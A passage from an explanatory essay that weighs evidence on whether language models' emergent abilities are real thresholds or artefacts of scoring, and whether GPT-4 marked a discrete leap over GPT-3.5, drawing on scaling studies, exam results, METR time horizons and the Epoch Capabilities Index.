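They then used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under one of two metrics: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a mark only if the right option gets the highest probability.

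Berti and colleagues object to the threshold in the automatic search. By their account, a combination of task, metric and model family counted as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. They give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, which most people would call a jump. The differences between successive models are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared difference is 100 and its square root is 10. Dividing the 85-point range by 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5.

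The threshold is even stricter than the example suggests. Results between 0 and 100 per cent can't vary by more than 100 points, so a score above 100 requires the typical difference between neighbouring models to be under one percentage point. Only a curve that is almost flat apart from its jump can pass. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too, but their own example would still fail. This suggests that the formula itself detects jumps poorly when a series has only a few models.

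The objection does not affect the 92 per cent figure, which came from Wei's list. But that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps are missing under the other metrics. Zhao and colleagues treat the remaining 8 per cent or so as abilities that stayed emergent. That doesn't quite follow, because those jumps appeared under two further metrics, and metrics other than exact match can also be sharp.

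A direct test keeps the task and models the same and changes only the metric. The team could do this for Google's LaMDA because BIG-Bench had published the model's outputs. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks.

This result needs care because a Brier score can improve while a model learns nothing about the answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes this point for questions with four options, where the score is the sum of the squared errors on all four and lower is better. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. A model that puts 0.7 on an option picked at random and 0.1 on each of the others is also right a quarter of the time, but its average score is 1.02.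 If training made the second model less overconfident, its score would fall smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 with no gain in knowledge. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could be of this kind, so it matters whether the improvement began before or after the models passed the score of an uninformed guess.

Berti and colleagues point to a few tasks on which performance jumped even under metrics that give partial credit, including questions about the periodic table, transcription into the phonetic alphabet and translation between French and English. One translation result used BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference version. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is also a sharp metric, because it multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words. A translation without a single matching four-word run therefore scores zero, however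 many words it gets right. This makes the BLEU result weak evidence against their claim that the jumps come from scoring.

Chance would also produce some apparent jumps, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million. The figures they give multiply to roughly 88,000, but that is still enough for some jumps to appear by chance.

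Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and argued that the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. The formula partly answers this objection, because a forecaster who has the per-token probabilities of several small models can extrapolate them to a larger model and raise the result to the power L. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting for this reason. But the method fails if the trend in per-token probabilities changes at a model size larger than any the forecaster has measured.

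### Making jumps on purpose

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps where nobody had reported any, in networks that process images. They trained autoencoders on photographs. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team then invented a harsher score, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the networks appeared to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

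The same effect appeared with handwritten characters. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, improved steadily at classifying single characters, but abruptly when they had to classify every character in a short sequence correctly to score a point. Another type of network, trained on handwritten digits, showed the same shift from steady to abrupt improvement as the number of digits it had to get right rose from one to five.

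These experiments show that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps reported in language models. The team claims that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and says explicitly that large language models may have real ones.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, looked for jumps that remain when the scoring is continuous. They plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can be better than a large one trained on little. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

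Three models of different sizes got about the same results when they had the same loss. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, which covered reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge, performance improved from the beginning. The other four were GSM8K (a set of grade-school mathematics problems), its Chinese translation, and two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

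The team rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and with the probability given to the right option, and the turning point remained under both. The Brier score improved before that point, but only from worse than an uninformed guess to as good as one. So for these two benchmarks, all-or-nothing scoring does not explain why performance stayed flat until the turning point.

The rescoring by Du and colleagues is the best evidence from models trained on ordinary text that scoring alone doesn't explain the jumps, but it has less to do with multi-step reasoning than it might seem. They rescored only the exam questions, which ask for one choice among four. For GSM8K, the benchmark that requires several steps, they report only exact-match results, with answers written out as a chain of thought. On such problems, exact-match scoring would produce a flat stretch followed by a rise even if the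 model improved smoothly, because it raises the accuracy on each part of the answer to the power of L, the number of parts. Even the exam results may not reflect knowledge alone, since Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the sudden improvement on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format.

Du and colleagues describe performance climbing gradually after the threshold, so the threshold marks the start of a graded ability rather than the point where the models gained it all at once.

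A model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 can reach the turning point if it is trained on enough text. The 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern as the others, while 28 further models of up to 6 billion parameters, trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the four harder benchmarks. GPT-4's loss can't be compared with the 2.2 threshold, because losses depend on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens, which differ between projects. But a threshold that such a small model can reach is unlikely to be what separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5.

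Loss may also be a less reliable guide than these results suggest. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on downstream tasks once the data no longer resembled their training text. They also report that Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models on it. The models abruptly began to learn the biographical facts at a certain model size, and again at a certain proportion of biographies in the mix. Both changes showed up in the loss itself, which rules out a scoring effect, but the task was memorising facts rather than multi-step reasoning.

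### Identical training, different outcomes

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random starts offer a third explanation that partly supports both camps. In this explanation, the jumps in individual networks are real, but the odds of success change smoothly. On a counting task, the team plotted accuracy against network size for each random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. With the same data and settings, one seed gave an almost straight line and another gave a sharp break. Two researchers who had each run only one of these seeds would have published opposite conclusions.

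The two clusters persisted under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. But a network that gets 39 digits right and one badly wrong does as poorly on this measure as one that gets them all badly wrong, so it isn't quite the remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. The language-model experiment is more convincing on this point. The team used the ordinary loss on MMLU answers and found two clusters that a statistical test could distinguish from a single group. In some settings, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. The same networks' pre-training loss formed a single smooth hump.

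A further experiment shows what the two clusters can consist of. The team trained small networks to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut based on word order. The team then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With three layers, most networks scored around 70 per cent, which means that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent because they consistently applied the correct rule, and some scored 0 because they consistently applied the shortcut.

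Here a discrete difference in behaviour corresponds to a recognisable difference in method, so scoring cannot fully explain the jumps. It is less clear how much this applies to a large commercial model. Each task has a single underlying rule, and the tests went beyond the training data by design. School mathematics, by contrast, calls on many skills, and GPT-4's training text presumably contained a great deal of it. If success depends on hundreds of small rules, the overall score will look graded even if a network learns each rule either completely or not at all.

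Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues (2023) that language modelling consists of many discrete subtasks, or quanta, and that larger networks learn more of them. If so, a task that requires several quanta will improve late and steeply, because a network has to learn them all. The arithmetic resembles raising the chance of getting each step right to the power of L, but uses the chance of having learned each quantum instead. A score averaged over many problems could look the same whether a network learns discrete quanta or gradually gets better at each step.

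The mix of questions on a test can also produce a jump in scores. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on the easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out and the average stayed flat. The average rose sharply once performance was improving on both groups.

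### Sudden changes during training

Some sudden changes appear during the training of a single network. The best-known is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, long after it has stopped improving on them, begins to solve new ones. Researchers first saw it in small networks that learned artificial arithmetic, and for some time it was unclear whether it also happened in more realistic settings.

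Berti and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced this late onset in multi-hop reasoning about real facts, but only after adding more facts to the training data. A multi-hop question requires a model to link separate facts, such as finding the country where a book's author was born. Of these results, this one is closest to the claim about GPT-4, because the ability that appeared late was a form of multi-step reasoning. It also shows that a network of a given size may or may not acquire the ability, depending on how many linked facts its training data contains.

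Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden change in a much simpler skill. They trained a network of 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare one character at a time, and found a distinct point at which its output changed from fragments to coherent words. The change appeared in their statistics on vocabulary and word length but not in the loss. This is slight evidence, because they used a single tiny model and did not test reasoning. The jump may also come from the scoring, as is suspected of the jumps on BIG-Bench, because a word counts as correct only if all its letters are.

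These experiments could support a break between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if the sudden change happened during GPT-4's training and not during GPT-3.5's. They don't indicate when it would happen in a model of that size.

### Thousands of public models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from short series of models. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, instead analysed a large population of models, using two sets of scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. One set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The other covered 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics and multi-step puzzles.

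None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores rose with model size along continuous curves, often with waves or dips. The gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond that point the gains became unpredictable, and scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

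The sample is large enough that the result probably doesn't depend on a few unusual models, but the method would tend to miss the kind of jump in dispute. Sun and Wang fitted smooth curves to the data, and a smooth curve blurs any step it passes through. More importantly, the model size at which an ability appears differs between families, as it did between GPT-3 and LaMDA. If each family had a sharp threshold at a different size, the average over all families would still rise gradually, as the average over Zhao and colleagues' random starts did. Many of the models on the leaderboard are also fine-tuned versions of others, so there are far fewer independent cases than models.

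The analysis does count against a universal threshold, a size at which all language models begin to reason. It doesn't establish whether particular models have their own thresholds. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, had earlier noted that size, type of training and architecture all affect scores, and that researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. Comparing models by size alone therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of training and architecture.

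### What carries over to GPT-4

Suppose that GPT-3.5 gets 10 per cent of a set of 20-step problems entirely right and GPT-4 gets 60 per cent. If the steps were independent, those scores would correspond to per-step reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.97. GPT-4 would be making about a quarter as many errors per step, which is a substantial but graded improvement. A 50-point gap on an exact-match test is therefore not evidence of a discrete ability unless some other measurement supports it.

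A jump that comes from the scoring may still matter a great deal to the person using the model. If the first model gets a whole tax calculation right in one of ten attempts and the second in six of ten, someone who needs a complete and correct calculation would reasonably say that only the second can do the job. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgements of quality may have thresholds of their own. In that case the threshold comes from what the user needs, and it would move if the calculation were shorter or if someone checked the intermediate results.

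The same reasoning applies to long-range consistency, although none of these studies measured it. If a report uses a technical term 100 times, and a model gets each use right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 37 per cent of its reports will be free of misuse. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about 90 per cent will be. A reader who judges whole reports as consistent or inconsistent would see a large difference between two models that differ by less than one percentage point at each use.

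The evidence for real thresholds is harder to apply to GPT-4. Du and colleagues could find theirs because they had dozens of saved copies of each model, and Zhao and colleagues could separate the effects of luck and size because they trained hundreds of networks. Outsiders can repeat neither analysis on GPT-4 because they lack saved copies from its training and smaller models of the same design. Developers also seldom train a model of that size more than once, because of the cost. If some part of GPT-4's reasoning depended on a lucky random seed, a second run with a different seed might have lacked it, but even OpenAI would have had no second run to compare.

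## GPT-4 compared with the models before and after it

OpenAI used smaller models built in the same way as GPT-4 to forecast two of GPT-4's results before its training finished. If GPT-4 had suddenly acquired an ability that mattered for those results, it should have beaten the forecasts.

### Predictions from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both forecasts, which relied on models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. To predict the final loss, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was accurate, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, because an ability that matters for only a few tokens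 could appear without visibly changing the average loss.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. Here OpenAI used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute and found that they roughly followed

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over problems, C is the compute, and α and k are positive constants. If k is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves the left-hand side. On problems of equal difficulty, a model with a pass rate of 1 per cent would then reach about 10, 32, 56 and 75 per cent after one, two, three and four tenfold increases in compute, so a pass rate can climb steeply and still be predictable. The formula has the same shape as the one Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact-match scores, with compute in place of the number of parameters.

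OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction it shows, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted, whereas a leap in ability would have made it do better than predicted.

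This is good evidence against a jump in coding ability, but OpenAI's method excluded any problem that GPT-4 could solve and the smaller models never could, which is where a jump would be easiest to see. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, and very low rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI included only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI hypothesised that the same relationship holds for all the problems, but did not show it.

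An outside forecast was less accurate. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a public post used scaling laws to predict that the model would score 79.4 per cent on the MMLU exam questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4. The forecast captured most of the rise from GPT-3's 43.9 per cent, but it predicted about 50 per cent more errors than GPT-4 made. GPT-4 may still have followed the trend, since the forecaster had assumed only about a quarter of the training compute that a later estimate gave the model. Small errors in predicted loss can also become large errors in predicted test scores. On the post's own fitted line, a loss of 1.85 per word instead of the predicted 1.87 would account for the whole difference between the predicted and actual scores.

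### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI gives a task called hindsight neglect as its example of a capability that is hard to predict. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether the person was right to take it. Suppose someone accepts a 10 per cent chance of winning $20 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $50, and happens to win. The expected value of the bet was 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 50, or −$43, so accepting it was a mistake despite the win. In the worked examples before the question, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can learn the false rule that anyone who wins made the right decision.

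Accuracy fell as size increased among the smaller models, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted an even lower score.

The result is much weaker evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The task has a yes-or-no answer, and working out expected values leads to a different answer than the shortcut does. A model could get steadily better at working out expected values and still answer wrong every time, until it relied on that method more than the shortcut. Its score would then go from very low to very high within a small range of ability. GPT-4 is also the only model in OpenAI's comparison past the point where the trend reverses, so the comparison can't show how sharp the reversal was. OpenAI adds that Jason Wei and others had recently reported a similar reversal, so the pattern was not unique to GPT-4.

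### Exam scores and percentiles

Exam results probably did more than anything else to create the impression of a leap. The best known is from the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 298 points out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. The 85-point gain is large, but it seems much less like a change in kind than a move from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

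The same gain in points raises a candidate's percentile more where many people have similar scores. On one chart of February results in Illinois, a rise from 250 points to 290 moves a candidate from the 26th percentile to the 85th. A rise from 300 to 340, also 40 points, moves a candidate only from the 90th to the 99th. GPT-3.5 scored below the crowded middle of the range and GPT-4 scored above it, so the gap between them looked larger in percentiles than in points.

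Martínez (2024) argues in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the 90th percentile was also too high. The exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The figure matches the February chart from Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's scores with those of other groups. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve around their average of 287.6, and estimated the curve's width from New York's pass rate.

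| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 (213 points) | GPT-4 (298 points) | Gap in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | about 10th | about 90th | 80 |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 67 |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 60 |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th | 45 |

Among people who passed, the paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile instead of the 45th. The models' scores are the same in every row, so the choice of comparison group can nearly halve the apparent improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A model halfway between the two, at about 255 points, would be at roughly the 18th percentile of first-time candidates. If OpenAI had released such a model, people would probably have called it weak and slightly better than GPT-3.5.

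The scores are also uncertain. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam, GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent of answers right, against 75.7 in the original test. Changing only the prompt moved its result on that half from about the 70th percentile of July candidates to the 95th. He has more serious doubts about the essay scores, because the lawyers who marked the essays reported no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and at first knew which ones GPT-4 had written. The researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a VnExpress news report. They disagree about how GPT-4 ranks against people, and Martínez still calls its improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap.

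Other exams in OpenAI's report show much smaller gains, or none. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got the same marks on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination and on two advanced high-school English exams. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-3.5 scored 36 out of 150, while GPT-4 scored 36 without access to the images and 30 with them. This lack of improvement on a reasoning-heavy contest would be odd if GPT-4 had crossed a general threshold in reasoning.

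The results on LeetCode, a website of programming problems, are more useful because they are sorted by difficulty.

| LeetCode problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Hard | 0 of 45 (0%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |

The full table fits a graded ability much better than a discrete one, since both models' success rates fall as the problems get harder and GPT-4's is higher throughout. The hard problems alone might suggest that GPT-4 had an ability GPT-3.5 lacked, but GPT-3.5's score of zero on them may be partly due to chance. A model that could solve 2 per cent of such problems would still fail all 45 about 40 per cent of the time.

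GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is the benchmark in the report that most directly requires several steps, and it shows one of the largest gains. GPT-4 solved 92.0 per cent of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 57.1 per cent, so the error rate fell by a factor of more than five. On MMLU it fell by slightly more than half, from 30 to 13.6 per cent. But OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, and it lists chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. Some of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from practice on similar problems and from the prompt.

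### Trick questions across ten models

Better evidence of a change in kind comes from questions designed to trick people. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave such questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to 455 people. The main test had 150 short mathematical problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat colony doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the problem is to find when the cave was half full. Many people answer 30 days, but the right answer is 59. Another 50 questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, contained a false assumption (the Ark was Noah's).

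| Model | Mathematical problems right | Fell for the trap | False assumptions noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | – |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | – |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | – |

The smallest models mostly gave irrelevant or confused answers. Their few successes seem accidental, because nearly all came on problems where the right answer is the number that appears most often in the question. As the models got larger and understood the questions better, they gave the wrong answers that the questions were designed to invite, and did so more often than people do. Then these errors largely disappeared. Hagendorff and colleagues call this change abrupt and consider it steeper than the general improvement in the models' abilities.

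The largest gains came before GPT-4. Accuracy on the mathematical problems rose by 54 percentage points between davinci-003 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and by another 37 with GPT-4. On the false assumptions, the gains were 56 points and 14. In the title of this study's preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) wrote that the errors disappeared in GPT-4. The published title has them disappearing in ChatGPT, which fits the numbers better.

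Model size is an unlikely cause of the difference in scores. OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by fine-tuning davinci-003 for conversation, so the two are probably about the same size. Hagendorff and colleagues consider whether the cause was more thorough training on human feedback or exposure to many similar problems. Either could produce a large difference without giving the network a new way to reason.

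Davinci-003 could also do better than its first scores suggested. When the team added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the mathematical questions, its accuracy rose from 5 to 28 per cent. A warning to check for invalid assumptions raised its score on the other questions from 18 to 54 per cent. Worked examples helped even more, with accuracy on problems like the one about the bats rising from 12 to 92 per cent after seven examples. These problems all have the same solution, the total time minus one unit, so the model may only have learned a formula. But the same could be true of ChatGPT, if its training included enough problems of this kind.

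The newer models usually wrote out their steps, but this can't be the main reason for their success, because they kept most of their accuracy with few or no written steps. When the team told them to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation, GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly and GPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 per cent.

The design of the test could also make a gradual change look abrupt. The team set the models to always pick the most probable token, so a slight shift in probability from the tempting answer to the right one could change the score sharply, as with hindsight neglect. Software generated two of the three kinds of mathematical problem, and the problems within each kind were so alike that a model could start solving dozens of them at once. The study does not report the probabilities that would have shown whether this happened. This objection is weaker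 for the questions with false assumptions, which were far more varied and showed a similar pattern, but those questions require a model to notice an error and involve little multi-step reasoning.

Kosinski made a stronger claim in public than the paper does. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, quotes him as saying that the ability to reason "emerged spontaneously". His example is that GPT-3 became able to solve such a task from one second to the next, without retraining. But that change came from prompting a finished model, as with the addition of large numbers.

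### GPT-4 in longer series

Comparing two neighbouring models can't show whether a gain was unusually large, because that depends on how fast the whole series was improving. The longest series covering multi-step tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software.

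In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Turned round, the formula gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If the horizon h is 3.5 minutes, the model succeeds on 33 per cent of 7-minute tasks when β is 1, but only 3 per cent when β is 5. A very large β would mean a sharp limit on how difficult a task the model can complete. The horizon can show whether GPT-4 was far above the trend in task length, but it can't show on its own whether an ability is discrete, since a model with a gentle decline and one with a sharp limit may have the same horizon.

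The research institute Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. It considers both gains consistent with the longer-term trend, in which the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025.

The result is less clear-cut when GPT-3.5 is included. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. The doubling times in this table are calculated from the gains and the release dates.

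| Comparison | Gain | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 4 times | 22 months | about 330 days |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 9 times | 12 months | about 115 days |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36 times | 34 months | about 195 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25 times | 29 months | about 190 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, revised tasks | 61 times | 29 months | about 150 days |

GPT-3.5 was below the trend and GPT-4, a year later, was about on it, so a user who moved from one to the other would have seen much faster progress than usual. The estimates are rough, however. METR's confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and at the lower end the gain over GPT-3.5 would be only about fourfold, close to the average for a year. The series also has only three models before GPT-4, and the trend line was partly fitted to the same models that are being compared with it.

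The last row differs because the tasks changed. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, though neither model had changed. METR thinks it likely that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and attributes only a small part of the shifts to new testing software. That software didn't affect GPT-4's result, because METR ran the new tasks on GPT-4 with the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model.

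METR did not retest GPT-3, so the 36-fold gain cannot be recalculated exactly for the revised tasks. If GPT-3's horizon had stayed at 9 seconds, GPT-4's gain over it would be about 23-fold. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent, its gain over GPT-4 would be about 49-fold instead of 61-fold. The size of each generation's gain therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and the revised tasks make GPT-5's gain look larger and GPT-4's smaller.

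The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. In Epoch AI's 2026 table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0. That 13-point gap is large, equal to about two years of progress at the pace of later models that do not reason at length.

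Within months of GPT-4's release, other models filled the gap between it and GPT-3.5 on the index. Google's PaLM 2-L, released two months after GPT-4, scores 114.7. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude Instant, from that July and August, score 119.5 and 121.1. OpenAI's June snapshot of GPT-4 scores 121.9, four points below the March version, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that it stayed at the top of the index for about a year, longer than any model since. This could mean that OpenAI had made an unusually large advance, or that its competitors took a long time to train models of similar size.

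### Whether the break came with reasoning models

Some researchers place the break after GPT-4, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) writes that the leap from GPT-4 to its successors "was not a continuation of prior scaling trends". On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163, out of a maximum of 180. In Ku's tests, the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions of a recent LSAT correctly, and four other reasoning models got between 96 and 99 per cent right with the same prompt.

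The Epoch index gives this view some support. After GPT-4, each new record holder was about one point above the last, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June 2024. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day that September, and they scored 136.6 and 135.8. In December, o1 reached 142.7. These two steps, of more than six points each, were the largest between record holders in the table up to mid-2026. The table begins in 2023, so it has no comparable figure for GPT-4's own step. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length.

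The timing of the acceleration fits the arrival of reasoning models less well. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent that October. Estimates of when a trend changed are seldom exact to the month, and Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Even after speeding up, the index still rose gradually. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which does not reason at length, scored 137.6, slightly above both o1-preview and o1-mini. Models could therefore reach the level of the first reasoning models without lengthy reasoning, which weakens the index's support for a discrete change.

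Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) note in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that GPT-5 consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. GPT-4 is a single model, so a difference in scores between the two may come from any of GPT-5's parts.

Ku's experiments isolate one of those parts, the long chain of thought. Users could switch it off in only two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Doing so lowered accuracy by at most 8 percentage points from about 98 per cent. Most of these models' LSAT performance therefore doesn't depend on reasoning at length during the test. It may still depend on their having been trained to reason, because the parameter changes from that training remain when the chain of thought is switched off.

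A long chain of thought is not enough for a high score either. Ku also tested two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model, R1. The small models wrote out their reasoning in the same format, but got 57 and 63 per cent right on a larger set of 1,037 LSAT questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, got 93 per cent, and R1, with 671 billion, got 98.

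## How GPT-4's accuracy falls as problems need more steps

Comparisons with earlier models show how much GPT-4 improved, but not whether its accuracy drops suddenly or gradually as problems need more steps. To test this, researchers need problems where they can count the steps and add more as needed, which most school mathematics tests don't allow. GSM8K problems, for example, take only two to eight steps, and about a tenth take more than five, according to *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024).

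### A multiplication as a graph

The most detailed results by problem size come from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on three kinds of problem. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, with which pet or car. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. For example, the best choice from the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 is 3 and 5.

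They described each problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which every node is a value and arrows run to it from the values needed to compute it. Long multiplication of 7 by 49 gives this graph:

| Layer | Operation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the digits | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | Multiply single digits | 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | Split the products into digits | 6 and 3, 2 and 8 |
| 3 | Add the tens column | 6 + 8 = 14 |
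| 4 | Write one digit and carry the other | 4, carry 1 |
| 5 | Add the hundreds column | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 6 | Join the digits | 343 |

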